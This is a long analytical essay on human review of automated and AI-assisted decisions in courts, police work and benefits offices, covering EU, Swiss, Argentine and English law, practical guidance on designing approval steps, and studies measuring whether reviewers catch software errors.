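In the European Union, police and prosecutors fall under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The article makes no exception for contracts or consent. Such decisions may rest on especially sensitive data only with suitable protection, and the article bans profiling that uses this data to discriminate.

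On its own, Article 11 would let a parliament authorise an automated conviction if the convicted person could then ask for human intervention. The right to a fair trial prevents this. Article 11 matters more for the many decisions made before a trial, such as putting someone on a watch list or stopping them at an airport.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered the automated screening of air passengers. Under an EU directive on passenger name records, airlines send booking data to a national unit, whose software compares it with police databases and with criteria meant to reveal unknown suspects. A person must review each match individually before the unit passes it on. According to figures before the Court, reviewers found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated search in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly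 flagged.

The review is an approval step, and the Court required much more than the "involvement" that Virginia requires. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that different officers treat similar matches alike and can detect discrimination. The unit must keep records that let someone check the review later. If the human result conflicts with the automated one, the police must, where relevant, prefer the human result. A court that hears a challenge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The traveller must, in principle, be able to do the same, except where state security is at risk.

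The Court also excluded self-learning systems that change their criteria or the weight of each criterion without human intervention. It relied on the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined", so the ruling does not ban machine learning in all police work. But the Court also reasoned more broadly that if nobody can explain why a program produced a match, the reviewer cannot assess it properly and the traveller may be unable to contest it. That argument applies equally to an opaque score in a criminal court.

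### Crime prediction, faces and judges under the AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

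Under the EU AI Act, the police may not rank a town's residents as likely burglars by age, debts and address, but they may use AI to search traffic footage for a car that a witness saw outside a burgled house. A reoffending score is harder to classify. The Act lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" through profiling as high-risk, so courts and police may use them with safeguards. A score that gives real weight to proven past offences is probably in this category, while one that relies only on upbringing, friends and attitudes may be banned. Human approval would not make a banned tool lawful, because the ban applies to its use.

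The Act requires two people to separately verify a remote biometric match, such as a face picked out of a crowd. If each checker overlooks one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook only one in 100. But two officers who look at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake, and the benefit shrinks further if one sees the other's answer first, which is why separate verification matters. EU or national law may exempt police and border authorities from the two-person rule where it considers the rule disproportionate. Even then, other provisions of the Act bar them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, which is the kind of limit that Virginia deleted.

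AI for judges is also high-risk if it helps them research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but software that only anonymises judgments or schedules hearings is not. According to recital 61, AI may support a judge but should not replace her, and the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". No article of the Act prohibits replacing judges with AI. For criminal judges, the first legal obstacle would be the right to a fair trial.

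In Italy, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, the evaluation of facts and evidence, and the measures the court adopts. This goes further than the Virginia section because it names the separate judgments that lead to a verdict. A judge who let software weigh the witnesses' evidence and then decided the sentence herself would comply with the Virginia section but not with the Italian article.

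Even under the Italian wording, it is difficult to separate assisting the judge from evaluating the evidence. If a program condenses 400 pages of witness statements into five and omits a contradiction, it has influenced the evaluation of the evidence, although it has formally decided nothing. To use the summary safely, a judge has to read at least the passages in the original statements on which guilt depends.

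### Penal orders without a signature in Switzerland

In Switzerland, a prosecutor can deal with a minor offence by penal order, which becomes a final judgment if the accused does not object in time. Prosecutors issue these orders in large numbers, so automating them is tempting. Two rulings of the Bundesgericht, the country's highest court, concern rubber stamps rather than AI, but they show how far an office can simplify the human part of the process.

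The Bundesgericht's *6B_684/2021* (2022), published as BGE 148 IV 445, concerned a driver who had allegedly passed two cars on the wrong side on a motorway in Basel. Office staff had stamped the order against him with a facsimile of the prosecutor's signature. The prosecution service argued that it strictly regulated the stamp, which staff could use only after the prosecutor had expressly released the case in the electronic system and handed over the file.

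The prosecutor was in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, since no order could go out until she released it. The court still held the order invalid. A handwritten signature identifies who decided on guilt and punishment and confirms that the document matches that decision. Releasing the file did not confirm the finished text in this way. Staff had also set the fees, within a cantonal scale, and the prosecutor had not confirmed them.

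The court rejected the argument that a large number of cases justifies a simpler procedure. It cited its reasoning in a 2016 ruling that if prosecutors are too busy even to sign, nobody can assume that they really decided guilt and punishment in each case. Staff may prepare a draft if the prosecutor then issues and signs it. By analogy, an AI draft would seem acceptable on the same condition, but a system that issued penal orders by default would not.

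The service then tried to repair its older orders. In the Bundesgericht's *6B_9/2024* (2025), a man had been fined 120 francs for driving into a pedestrian zone and not carrying his vehicle papers. After the 2022 ruling, the prosecutor signed the man's order by hand and sent it to the court again. The Bundesgericht held that a late signature can cure an oversight, but not a deliberate practice of leaving signatures out. By then more than four and a half years had passed since the drive, and the canton had to pay the man 3,000 francs for the last appeal.

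Under these rulings, a stamped order is invalid if someone challenges it but is not automatically void, so people who never objected generally remain convicted. Courts could use the signature rule to identify orders that had no decision-maker, but someone who signs AI drafts without reading them would still satisfy it. A defence lawyer could extend the court's remark about workload to such cases. If records show that a prosecutor spent four seconds on each order, the lawyer has a good argument that she did not decide on guilt, even though her signature is genuine.

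### The line the judge forgot to delete

In an Argentine case, a judge signed the ruling, but its contents were disputed. On 4 June 2025 a court in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for a robbery in which someone broke into a flat and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The main evidence came from neighbours' security cameras. A police officer had recognised the man in the footage, and an expert had compared the images with photographs of him and his car. The defence objected to both the recognition and the comparison.

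The judge rejected these objections in part IV of his written judgment. A line just above that part, evidently addressed to him by an AI assistant, offered a re-edited version "ready to copy and paste".

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a conviction on 15 October and ordered a new trial before a different judge. It had noticed a stray line in the trial judgment while examining the defence's complaints. The leading opinion, by Judge Carina Estefanía, gave several reasons for the annulment. The trial judge had not disclosed that he used AI, and his instructions to it were unknown, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. He had apparently given the assistant the names of people in the case. He had also signed the judgment with the stray line in it, which showed that his review had been deficient at best. Together,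 these facts suggested that he had probably delegated the decision, which would violate the right to one's "natural judge", the court that the law designated in advance to decide the case.

On 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, overturned the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge states, not how he reached them. His deliberation is secret, and he need not account for the materials he used or discarded. A judgment is void only if a defect substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm, and the use of AI does not prove either.

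The same court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had issued the *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which require trained professionals to review all AI output before they use it in a case. The court confirmed that these rules bind judges and that human control must be "real, critical and prior" to the judgment. But a breach is a matter of professional duty and does not by itself undo a conviction. The court sent the case back for a new appeal panel to decide the defence's original complaints.

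The reversal is easier to defend than it may look. The stray line proved that the judge had used an assistant, but not that the assistant had decided anything. He had announced the guilty verdict at the end of the trial, before delivering the written reasons. The word "re-edited" would also fit an assistant that polished his own draft. The appeal court admitted that it would never have discovered the use of AI if he had deleted the line. A rule that annuls such judgments would mainly catch judges who copy carelessly and would miss a judge who delegated everything and proofread the result.

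Still, the higher court insists on real and critical control but gives the convicted person no way to find out whether there was any. Part IV contained a better clue to this than the stray line. It said the video evidence was played at the trial, but another appeal judge, Martín Zacchino, pointed out that the prosecution never played it. Someone who had sat through the trial and read the draft attentively should have caught that. The higher court did not discuss the error, although a review confined to the stated reasons can deal with it, because the defence had complained that nobody showed the footage in court.

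In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) asks why an AI draft should be worse than a law clerk's. Judges around the world sign texts that their clerks wrote, and few people think this unconstitutional. A clerk has usually read the file and answers to the court for mistakes, whereas a chatbot may invent facts or precedents, but Giammalva Bonfigli argues that these differences only make checking more important. He thinks what matters for either kind of draft is whether anyone can verify that the judge critically examined it.

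This seems the right standard for criminal judgments, but it is demanding. Clerks' drafts rarely meet it either, since courts normally infer the judge's control from signs such as whether the judgment is consistent with the file and free of gross errors. For AI drafts, a court could keep a confidential record of the prompts, the output and the judge's changes, which a higher court could open if the judgment contained an error like the one in the Esquel case. This would protect the secrecy of deliberation in ordinary cases.

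Disclosing the use of AI is a simpler step. Giammalva Bonfigli contrasts Esquel with a Colombian health case in which the judge included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court let that judgment stand in 2024 (T-323/2024) but insisted that a human judge must make the decision. In October 2026 the Argentine province of La Pampa adopted a protocol requiring judges to verify AI output and label documents they prepared with AI, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Such labels help the defence identify which documents to check, but they do not show how carefully the judge reviewed the AI output.

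Argentine courts have started to treat lawyers' documents in the same way. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that a criminal appeal court in Morón found fragments of AI-generated text in a lawyer's appeal and held that they were not in themselves a reason to void the appeal. The consequences depended on whether his arguments were sound and whether anyone had suffered harm.

### A guilty plea without a magistrate in England

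English law seems to depart from the above in its automatic online conviction option, under which people are convicted without a judge. Under section 16G of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 (*Part I Criminal Jurisdiction and Procedure*, 2023), the accused receives an electronic notice of the option. If she accepts, she pleads guilty and agrees to both the conviction and the penalty. Under section 16H, she is then convicted "by virtue of accepting". The option is available only to adults and organisations, and only for minor offences that carry no prison sentence and that the Lord Chancellor has named in regulations.

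The government announced the plan in February 2017, with a pilot covering three offences. The Legal Education Foundation lists these as failing to produce a ticket on a train, failing to produce one on a tram, and fishing with an unlicensed rod. According to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, the justice ministry denied that a "computer or algorithm" would sentence anyone. The denial is fair in one sense, because the regulations fix the penalty for each offence in advance, so the software only looks it up and no AI estimates anything about the accused.

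The procedure appears not to be in use. Section 16H has been in force since 7 November 2023, but it has no effect until regulations name the offences it covers. The government put draft regulations before Parliament in December 2023, according to UK Parliament's record. The official copy of *The Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024) is still marked with a notice that the regulations have "not yet been made".

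The option is still a useful test of the principle. A person must act before the penalty is imposed, but that person is the accused, not an official. Her guilty plea replaces the prosecution's proof, and she can refuse the offer and have a magistrate consider her case. If she admits guilt and the penalty is fixed, a judge would have little left to decide. The stricter standard for criminal cases mainly protects people whose guilt or punishment is in dispute, and the option leaves those disputes to the courts.

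Whether the plea is genuine remains a question for a judge. Suppose a passenger's phone dies and she cannot show the ticket she bought. She may have a defence, or at least a good explanation, but she pleads guilty on screen to end the matter quickly. A magistrate who read her account might notice the problem. In *Natsvlishvili and Togonidze v. Georgia* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a plea bargain provided that the accused agreed voluntarily, with full knowledge of the facts and consequences, and that a court sufficiently reviewed the bargain. That case involved much more serious charges, so a minor fine may need less stringent safeguards. The ministry promised plain language, advice and a power for courts to set aside a conviction if the accused had not understood what she was accepting, but she would have to ask the court to use that power.

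A fixed penalty also ignores the accused's means. Kent Law Society objected that the system would treat a passenger who could not afford a ticket like one who chose not to buy it. The passenger who could not afford one can still ask a magistrate to consider her poverty, but only if she realises that she should decline the offer. A designer could reduce both risks by adding a text box for comments and sending the case to a magistrate whenever the accused writes anything that sounds like a defence or mentions hardship. If the software set each fine according to a prediction about the accused, instead of applying a fixed penalty, she could not tell from a published rule what she was agreeing to, and her consent would be a much weaker substitute for a judge.

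## Setting up an approval step

Laws that require an official to approve a decision rarely specify what the official sees on screen, how many cases they handle each day, or what form they fill in when they disagree with the software. These details largely determine whether the official's approval ever changes a result. Suppose a benefits office's software drafts 60,000 decisions a year, and an officer must approve each one before it goes out.

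Two regulators offer practical advice on setting up an approval step. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) explains why human oversight often fails, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the lessons into a self-assessment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch authority that fined Uber, issued *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) as a consultation draft in March 2025 and announced the final guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). None of this advice is binding, and much of it consists of questions whose answers an office still has to weigh.

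### The reviewer and her powers

An officer who approves claims should be able to decide them without the software. In its draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also expects her to know in general terms how the software reaches its results, because otherwise she would have to repeat the whole assessment to judge one output. Few people know both housing benefit law and statistics, so the authority suggests a team in which caseworkers decide the claims and technical colleagues help them evaluate the software. A team costs more. The office should also still name one person who decides, because each member may assume that someone else has checked the difficult part.

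Technical knowledge does not make an officer independent, because an officer can understand a fraud model thoroughly and still follow it every time. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of Dutch public bodies, reports the commentator F. Çapkurt's objection that the Dutch authority emphasises what the official knows about the profiling, while the EU's Court of Justice emphasises how far the profile influences what the official does.

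The approving official's powers matter at least as much. Suppose the software proposes €180 a month in housing benefit and the right amount is €240. If she can only issue the letter or block it, the claimant gets either too little or nothing. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, call this role "trivial monitoring", because the person can stop the process but cannot otherwise influence the result. They want at least an "endpoint action", in which the person completes the decision herself, and ideally "involved interaction", in which the software prompts her for input repeatedly along the way. For instance, she might decide whether a back payment counts as income before the software calculates anything.

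After many exchanges between the officer and the software, it may be impossible to tell which one caused a mistake. For ordinary claims, it is probably enough to let the officer correct the data and change the amount at the end, and the software's questions can be limited to disputed facts.

The EDPS advises including the power to override the system in the officer's written task description and letting her halt the whole system if she suspects a systematic fault. It also recommends that more than one person independently check decisions that have legal effects or a high impact. Nearly every benefit decision has legal effects, so an office that followed this advice to the letter would double its reviewing staff. It makes more sense to reserve the second reviewer for the most serious decisions, such as stopping someone's entire income. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's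 answer before deciding, and the office needs a rule for settling disagreements between them.

### What the reviewer sees

An officer who sees only the proposal has nothing to test it against. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives two examples of errors that a person would quickly recognise. In one, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like fraud. In the other, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. To recognise and correct such errors, the officer needs the original form, sometimes a conversation with the claimant, and a way to change the data.

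Extra material takes time to read, and some details may prejudice the officer. Requests for further documents also burden the claimant. The EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that the review does not require. A sensible screen would show the facts relevant under the statute and link each one to the document that proves it.

The way a result is presented also influences the approver. A red fraud score suggests guilt before she has opened the file, and a score of 0.5 means little unless she knows what produced it and how other people score. The EDPS recommends showing the software's confidence level and the reasons for its result, but also warns that explanations can make people trust a wrong output more. In one experiment it cites, clinicians chose treatments less accurately when incorrect advice came with a simple explanation.

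The best explanations are ones the approving official can check. "Income too high" only repeats the conclusion. If the explanation reads "€1,940, March payslip, page 3", she can look at the payslip and may notice that €600 of the sum was a back payment.

### Deciding before the software's answer appears

People tend to hold on to the first information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. An officer who sees the software's assessment of "refuse" before reading the file may read it looking for reasons to refuse. The EDPS suggests considering whether to hide the assessment until the officer has recorded her own view or asks to see it.

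In the benefits office, the official would read the application, choose "grant", "refuse" or "more information needed", and enter the fact that decided the matter. She would see the AI's draft only after that. If it differed from her view, she would return to the disputed point. The office would also learn how often the draft changed her mind, which it cannot learn from the agreement rate alone.

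If the officer must record her own answers before she sees the software's draft, she has to read every file properly, which takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Hiding the draft can also withhold useful help, such as a note that a pension statement on page 60 contradicts the form. The office can reduce this problem by showing contradictions and missing documents at once and hiding only the proposed outcome. A hurried officer may also click any answer just to reveal the draft, so the office can check her first answers against the files in a few cases.

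If the office sends the reviewer only the proposed refusals, she knows what the software proposed as soon as a file arrives, even if the screen hides it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select, so that the reviewer cannot blindly trust the selection. Adding some proposed grants to the queue of refusals would have the same effect, but would give her more cases to review.

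### Time and records

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declines to name an ideal review time because the time needed depends on the decision. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. The office should therefore measure review time before launch by having several officers work through realistic test files at a careful pace.

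Setting a daily maximum number of claims, rather than a minimum, protects the time reviewers have for each one. According to the EDPS, many employees in Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without proper review because their targets put volume above accuracy. The EDPS's later checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review. A maximum lets a backlog grow when too many claims arrive, but managers can then see that they need more staff, which hurried approvals would hide.

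An office needs records to prove that a review took place. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) describes more than 100 tools that the Dutch tax administration uses to select cases for extra attention. The administration reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent. The authority replied that the administration still had to assess whether the reported intervention was meaningful.

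For each case, the officer could record the decisive fact, the document that supports it and anything she changed. The software can log which documents she opened and when. Neither record proves that she thought about the case, and her sentences may all look alike after a few hundred claims. The form should be short, because two minutes per case across 60,000 cases a year adds up to 2,000 hours, more than one full-time officer works.

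### The price of disagreeing

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override the category but rarely did. The EDPS recounts that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

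An office can create the same incentive without threatening anyone. At 12 minutes a case, an officer completes 35 cases in a seven-hour day. If agreeing takes one click but overriding requires a form and a manager's signature that add 24 minutes, each override leaves her time for two fewer cases. If her manager counts completed cases, she will soon notice that overrides lower her total.

There are still reasons to scrutinise overrides, because officers have biases, may treat similar claimants differently, and in some cases distrust software even when it is more accurate than they are. The problem is scrutinising only overrides. The EDPS asks institutions to record and analyse every override, but suggests reviewing only a sample of decision logs, for example 10 per cent. Managers who did exactly this would examine an officer's disagreements with the software about ten times as often as her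 agreements.

It would be better for the office to use the same short form for approvals and overrides, and to check the same share of each. The office should also credit the officer with the time an override takes. If a manager must countersign every refusal, the rule should apply whether the refusal came from the software or the officer.

### Who answers for a failure

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human-in-the-loop systems into five categories. The table applies these categories to the benefits office and assigns responsibility for each failure to whoever could have prevented it.

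| Category | Example | Who should usually answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI components | The software misreads a new type of payslip | The supplier, and the office that accepted the software |
| Process and workflow | The officer has three minutes, or cannot change the amount | The office's managers |
| Human–machine interface | The screen hides the evidence, or nobody trained her to use it | The office and the supplier |
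| Human component | She is tired, overloaded or afraid to object | Mostly the office; the officer for deliberate or serious neglect |
| Outside circumstances | A statute sets an impossible deadline | The legislature or ministry |

The human category needs care because it includes fatigue, overload and automation bias, which the officer's employer often causes. If a manager halves the staff and then records the remaining officers' mistakes as "human errors", he has misclassified them, because his decision caused them.

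The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, which Chiodo and colleagues use as a case, shows how misleading it can be to blame the last person involved. The alarm worked, but the message did not specify where the fire was. The employee who received it was on his third day in the job and working alone. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade, but could not reach him. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. Chiodo and colleagues identify eight failures in this case and place only one, a lack of courage, in their human category.

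They oppose making the reviewer solely liable unless she acted maliciously or with serious negligence, and even then they hold designers responsible for preventing this. Their view seems right for an officer who misses an error in the three minutes her office allows, but less convincing for one who has an hour, a clear screen and full authority and still signs without opening the file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes a middle position. It says organisations should not punish reviewers for honest mistakes but should check the quality of their work, and that wrong decisions may have consequences for reviewers.

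The office should answer to the claimant for an error, however it handles the matter internally, because it chose the software and set the workload. The EDPS recommends looking for the underlying cause of a serious error instead of someone to blame. If an officer approved a wrong refusal, the office should find out how many cases she had that day, what her screen showed and whether colleagues missed the same error.

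### Eight officers or two

Suppose tests show that a careful review takes 12 minutes on average. The staffing sum is then simple:

- 60,000 outputs × 12 minutes = 720,000 minutes, or 12,000 hours a year.
- 12,000 hours ÷ 1,500 working hours per officer = eight officers.

If the office has only two officers, they have 3,000 hours between them, or three minutes per case. In three minutes, an officer might compare a name and an amount with the form. She would not have time to read the evidence, form her own view, telephone a claimant and record her reasons, so her approval would probably fail the legal test of meaningful involvement.

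Eight officers is a minimum. If one case in ten needs a second independent review of the same length, the office needs another 1,200 hours. If officers override one draft in 20 and each override takes 20 extra minutes, that adds 1,000 hours. The total is then 14,200 hours, which requires nine and a half officers. Seasonal peaks can increase that number, because an office staffed for the yearly average may have too few officers for the claimants who apply in the busiest month.

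The office should do this calculation before it buys the software. If deciding a claim entirely by hand takes 20 minutes, 60,000 claims take 20,000 hours, or the work of about 13 officers. With proper approval, the software saves the work of about five officers. A business case that puts the saving at 11 has left out most of the review time.

If the office cannot find eight officers, it can **narrow the class of cases** that the software handles. At 12 minutes each, two officers can approve 15,000 outputs a year. Narrowing works well when the software creates the work. If it flags existing payments for investigation, for example, the office can raise the threshold until it produces 15,000 flags instead of 60,000, and accept that it will miss some overpayments. Narrowing works badly when the outputs are answers to claims, because someone still has to decide the other 45,000 by hand.

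The office can also **change to supervision** for part of the work, where the law allows it. If 45,000 of the outputs grant the claim in full and a statute permits automatic grants, the software can issue those by default while the two officers approve the remaining 15,000. The officers will need extra hours to supervise the grants, and still more if the office mixes some grants into their queue so that they can't assume every case there is a refusal. The office should also apply the safeguards for automated decisions to the automatic grants.

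An office should not deploy the system if the law requires a person to decide every case and the office can neither reduce the number of cases nor hire enough staff, or if the software is so unreliable that officers must constantly repair its drafts. The EDPS advises against putting any system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. That advice is sound for software that drafts whole decisions, because an officer who has to rewrite most of them might as well start from the file, but it is too strict for a first filter such as Queensland's traffic cameras, where there are enough reviewers to discard most of what the AI selects. The office can still use software to find missing documents and calculate amounts, and have the officer propose the outcome.

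## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A benefits office that hires eight officers and gives them twelve minutes a case still does not know whether they improve its decisions. They will correct some of the software's mistakes, miss others, and change some results that were right. The office can find out how often each happens only by testing the officers on cases where it already knows the right answer.

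### The net gain from review

Suppose the software produces N outputs. Let *e* be the share of them that is wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers put right, and *w* the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. The reviewers then correct N × e × c decisions and spoil N × (1 − e) × w, so:

net gain = N × [e × c − (1 − e) × w]

Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w. An officer who notices a wrong amount but replaces it with another wrong amount has not corrected it, so the case does not count towards c.

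If 5 per cent of 10,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 40 per cent of those 500 errors, they correct 200 decisions. If they also wrongly change 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct outputs, they add 190 errors. At twelve minutes a case, the review takes 2,000 hours and produces a net gain of ten correct decisions.

Forty per cent sounds far better than 2 per cent is bad, but there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. The balance therefore depends heavily on how accurate the software is:

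| Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Errors caught (40%) | Correct outputs spoiled (2%) | Net gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 400 | 180 | +220 |
| 500 | 200 | 190 | +10 |
| 200 | 80 | 196 | −116 |

These reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce when the software is wrong about 4.8 per cent of the time. If a new version cuts the software's error rate from 5 to 2 per cent, the same officers, working as before, will introduce more errors than they correct. Claimants still benefit from the upgrade, since the errors left after review fall from 490 to 316, but without the review there would be only 200. An office should therefore repeat the test whenever its software changes substantially.

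The formula also counts every error as equally bad. If most of the 200 corrections reversed wrongful refusals, and most of the 190 errors that reviewers introduced were overpayments of a few euros, the review did much more good than a net gain of ten correct decisions would indicate. The office can give the two kinds of error different weights, as long as it chooses the weights before it sees the results.

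### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Managers usually have only one figure, the rate at which reviewers override the software. That rate counts good and bad overrides together. In the example above it is 3.9 per cent, and it would be the same if all 390 overrides had corrected errors.

Two offices might each override 100 of 10,000 outputs, a rate of 1 per cent. In one, the software made 100 errors and the officers caught them all. In the other, it made 2,000 errors and the officers caught one in 20, which left 1,900 people with a wrong decision.

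The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that advisers in the Polish job centres, whose managers often discouraged overrides, changed fewer than one profile in 100. The advisers probably let errors pass, but only a comparison with correct profiles could have shown this.

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) compares the decisions of a California court that reviewed cases without AI with the research team's own check of the same cases. A default judgment is one against a defendant who has not responded to the lawsuit, and these cases concerned consumer debts that a company had bought from the original lender. In a random sample of 100 requests for such judgments, the court had rejected none on the requirements that the team examined, although six had defects that should have ruled out any judgment. Without the team's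 check, the lack of rejections could have meant that every request was sound.

### Planting known errors

To measure c and w, an office can take closed files, have experts decide them again, and give its officers copies with draft decisions attached. Some drafts contain a realistic error, such as a back payment counted as monthly income. The rest are correct, so that the office can measure wrongful overrides. If the office mixes the test files into ordinary work, its system must intercept them before any letter goes out.

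Some of the test errors should be problems that the software failed to flag. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which an officer follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which an officer overlooks a problem because no alert appeared. A test made up only of false fraud alerts would not detect errors of omission.

Establishing the right answers takes effort even when the rules are fairly mechanical. Worledge and colleagues had three law students label each of 200 cases independently, at about 14 minutes a case, and used the majority label. The students' labels matched in every case on whether there was a valid sworn declaration, but in only 85 per cent of cases on the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. Where experts disagree about a file, what looks like an officer's mistake may be a defensible reading, so the office should leave such files out of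 the test or report them separately.

Some decisions have no right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that no standard outside the legal procedure can establish that a court's decision was correct. Much the same is true of a hardship payment whose amount is discretionary. The office can still put a factual error in the draft decision on such a payment, such as a wrong eviction date, and see whether the officer notices.

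A test needs more cases than managers may expect. If officers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent. Wrongful overrides are rarer and so harder to measure. If officers wrongly override 10 of 500 correct decisions, the estimated rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could be 1.1 or 3.6 per cent. In the example of 10,000 outputs, the lower rate would mean a net gain of nearly 100 correct decisions and the higher rate a net loss of nearly 150. Test results can also overstate how well officers perform, because if one file in five contains a planted error, they will soon become more suspicious than they are in their ordinary work.

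A single missed error is weak evidence about the officer who missed it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that one decision will rarely prove automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. They expect the practical evidence in a lawsuit to be an expert's assessment of the officer's working conditions, including the time stamps on her decisions.

### The software alone as a yardstick

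Many experiments compare people who have AI advice with people who do not, which shows whether the software helps the person. To find out whether the person improves on the software, the office must also know how the software would have done alone. For yes-or-no decisions, the net gain per output from review is the accuracy of software and reviewer together minus the accuracy of the software alone.

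Worledge and colleagues measured all three. They built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. The assistant checked seven legal requirements in each debt case and linked its recommendations to quotations from the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with ten minutes per case. Half of the students used the assistant and half did not, and the study yielded 217 case reviews from each group.

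| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Students' contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Date of last payment, time limit | 78% | 86% | 88% | +2 points |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% | +2 points |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% | 0 |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% | −3 points |

The assistant clearly helped the students. Averaged over all the requirements, those who had it were 5.6 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster. They added much less to the assistant's own performance, doing better than the assistant alone on four of the seven requirements, the same on two and worse on one. These differences are only a few points and could partly be chance.

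The last row of the table also shows that overall accuracy can hide an important change. The students scored 90 per cent on that requirement with or without the assistant. But the study's figures imply that unaided students found 11 of the 19 defective requests and wrongly rejected about 14 valid ones, while students with the assistant found 18 and wrongly rejected about 20. Finding seven more defects probably outweighs making about six more wrongful rejections, because a creditor whose valid request fails can usually file it again, while a debtor who never answered the lawsuit may lose part of his wages.

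The court's own staff may get different results. They know the work better than the students did, but they may have as little as four minutes a case, and after months of using the assistant they might come to trust it too much. The team plans a year-long study at the court.

A second experiment from 2026 gave a much worse result. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studied 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they knew which were wrong, and varied the chatbot's overall accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent.

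Caseworkers without help correctly answered 38 per cent of the questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong chatbot suggestion. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 per cent and a wrong one cut it to 18.5 per cent. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, from 75 to about 30 per cent. Many people who knew the answer evidently gave it up when the chatbot contradicted them.

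In the formula, c was 18.5 per cent and w about 27 per cent. If those rates held throughout, the chatbot would have to be wrong nearly 60 per cent of the time before the caseworkers improved on it. A real chatbot built for such caseworkers answered 85 per cent of the study's questions correctly.

The caseworkers accepted bad suggestions and rejected good ones because they could not tell them apart. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy. They said they followed it about 70 per cent of the time, and this rate did not vary significantly with its quality. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly.

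The caseworkers' results probably differed from the law students' because the students could check the suggestions. The students had the case file and a link to the relevant page, whereas Gosciak and colleagues had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. A reviewer who can't check a suggestion has to decide how far to trust its source, and these caseworkers had no good basis for deciding that.

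### Following advice and resisting it

Psychologists found automation bias mainly in aviation and health care, where staff had long worked with reliable machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for it in government with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that human consultants had.

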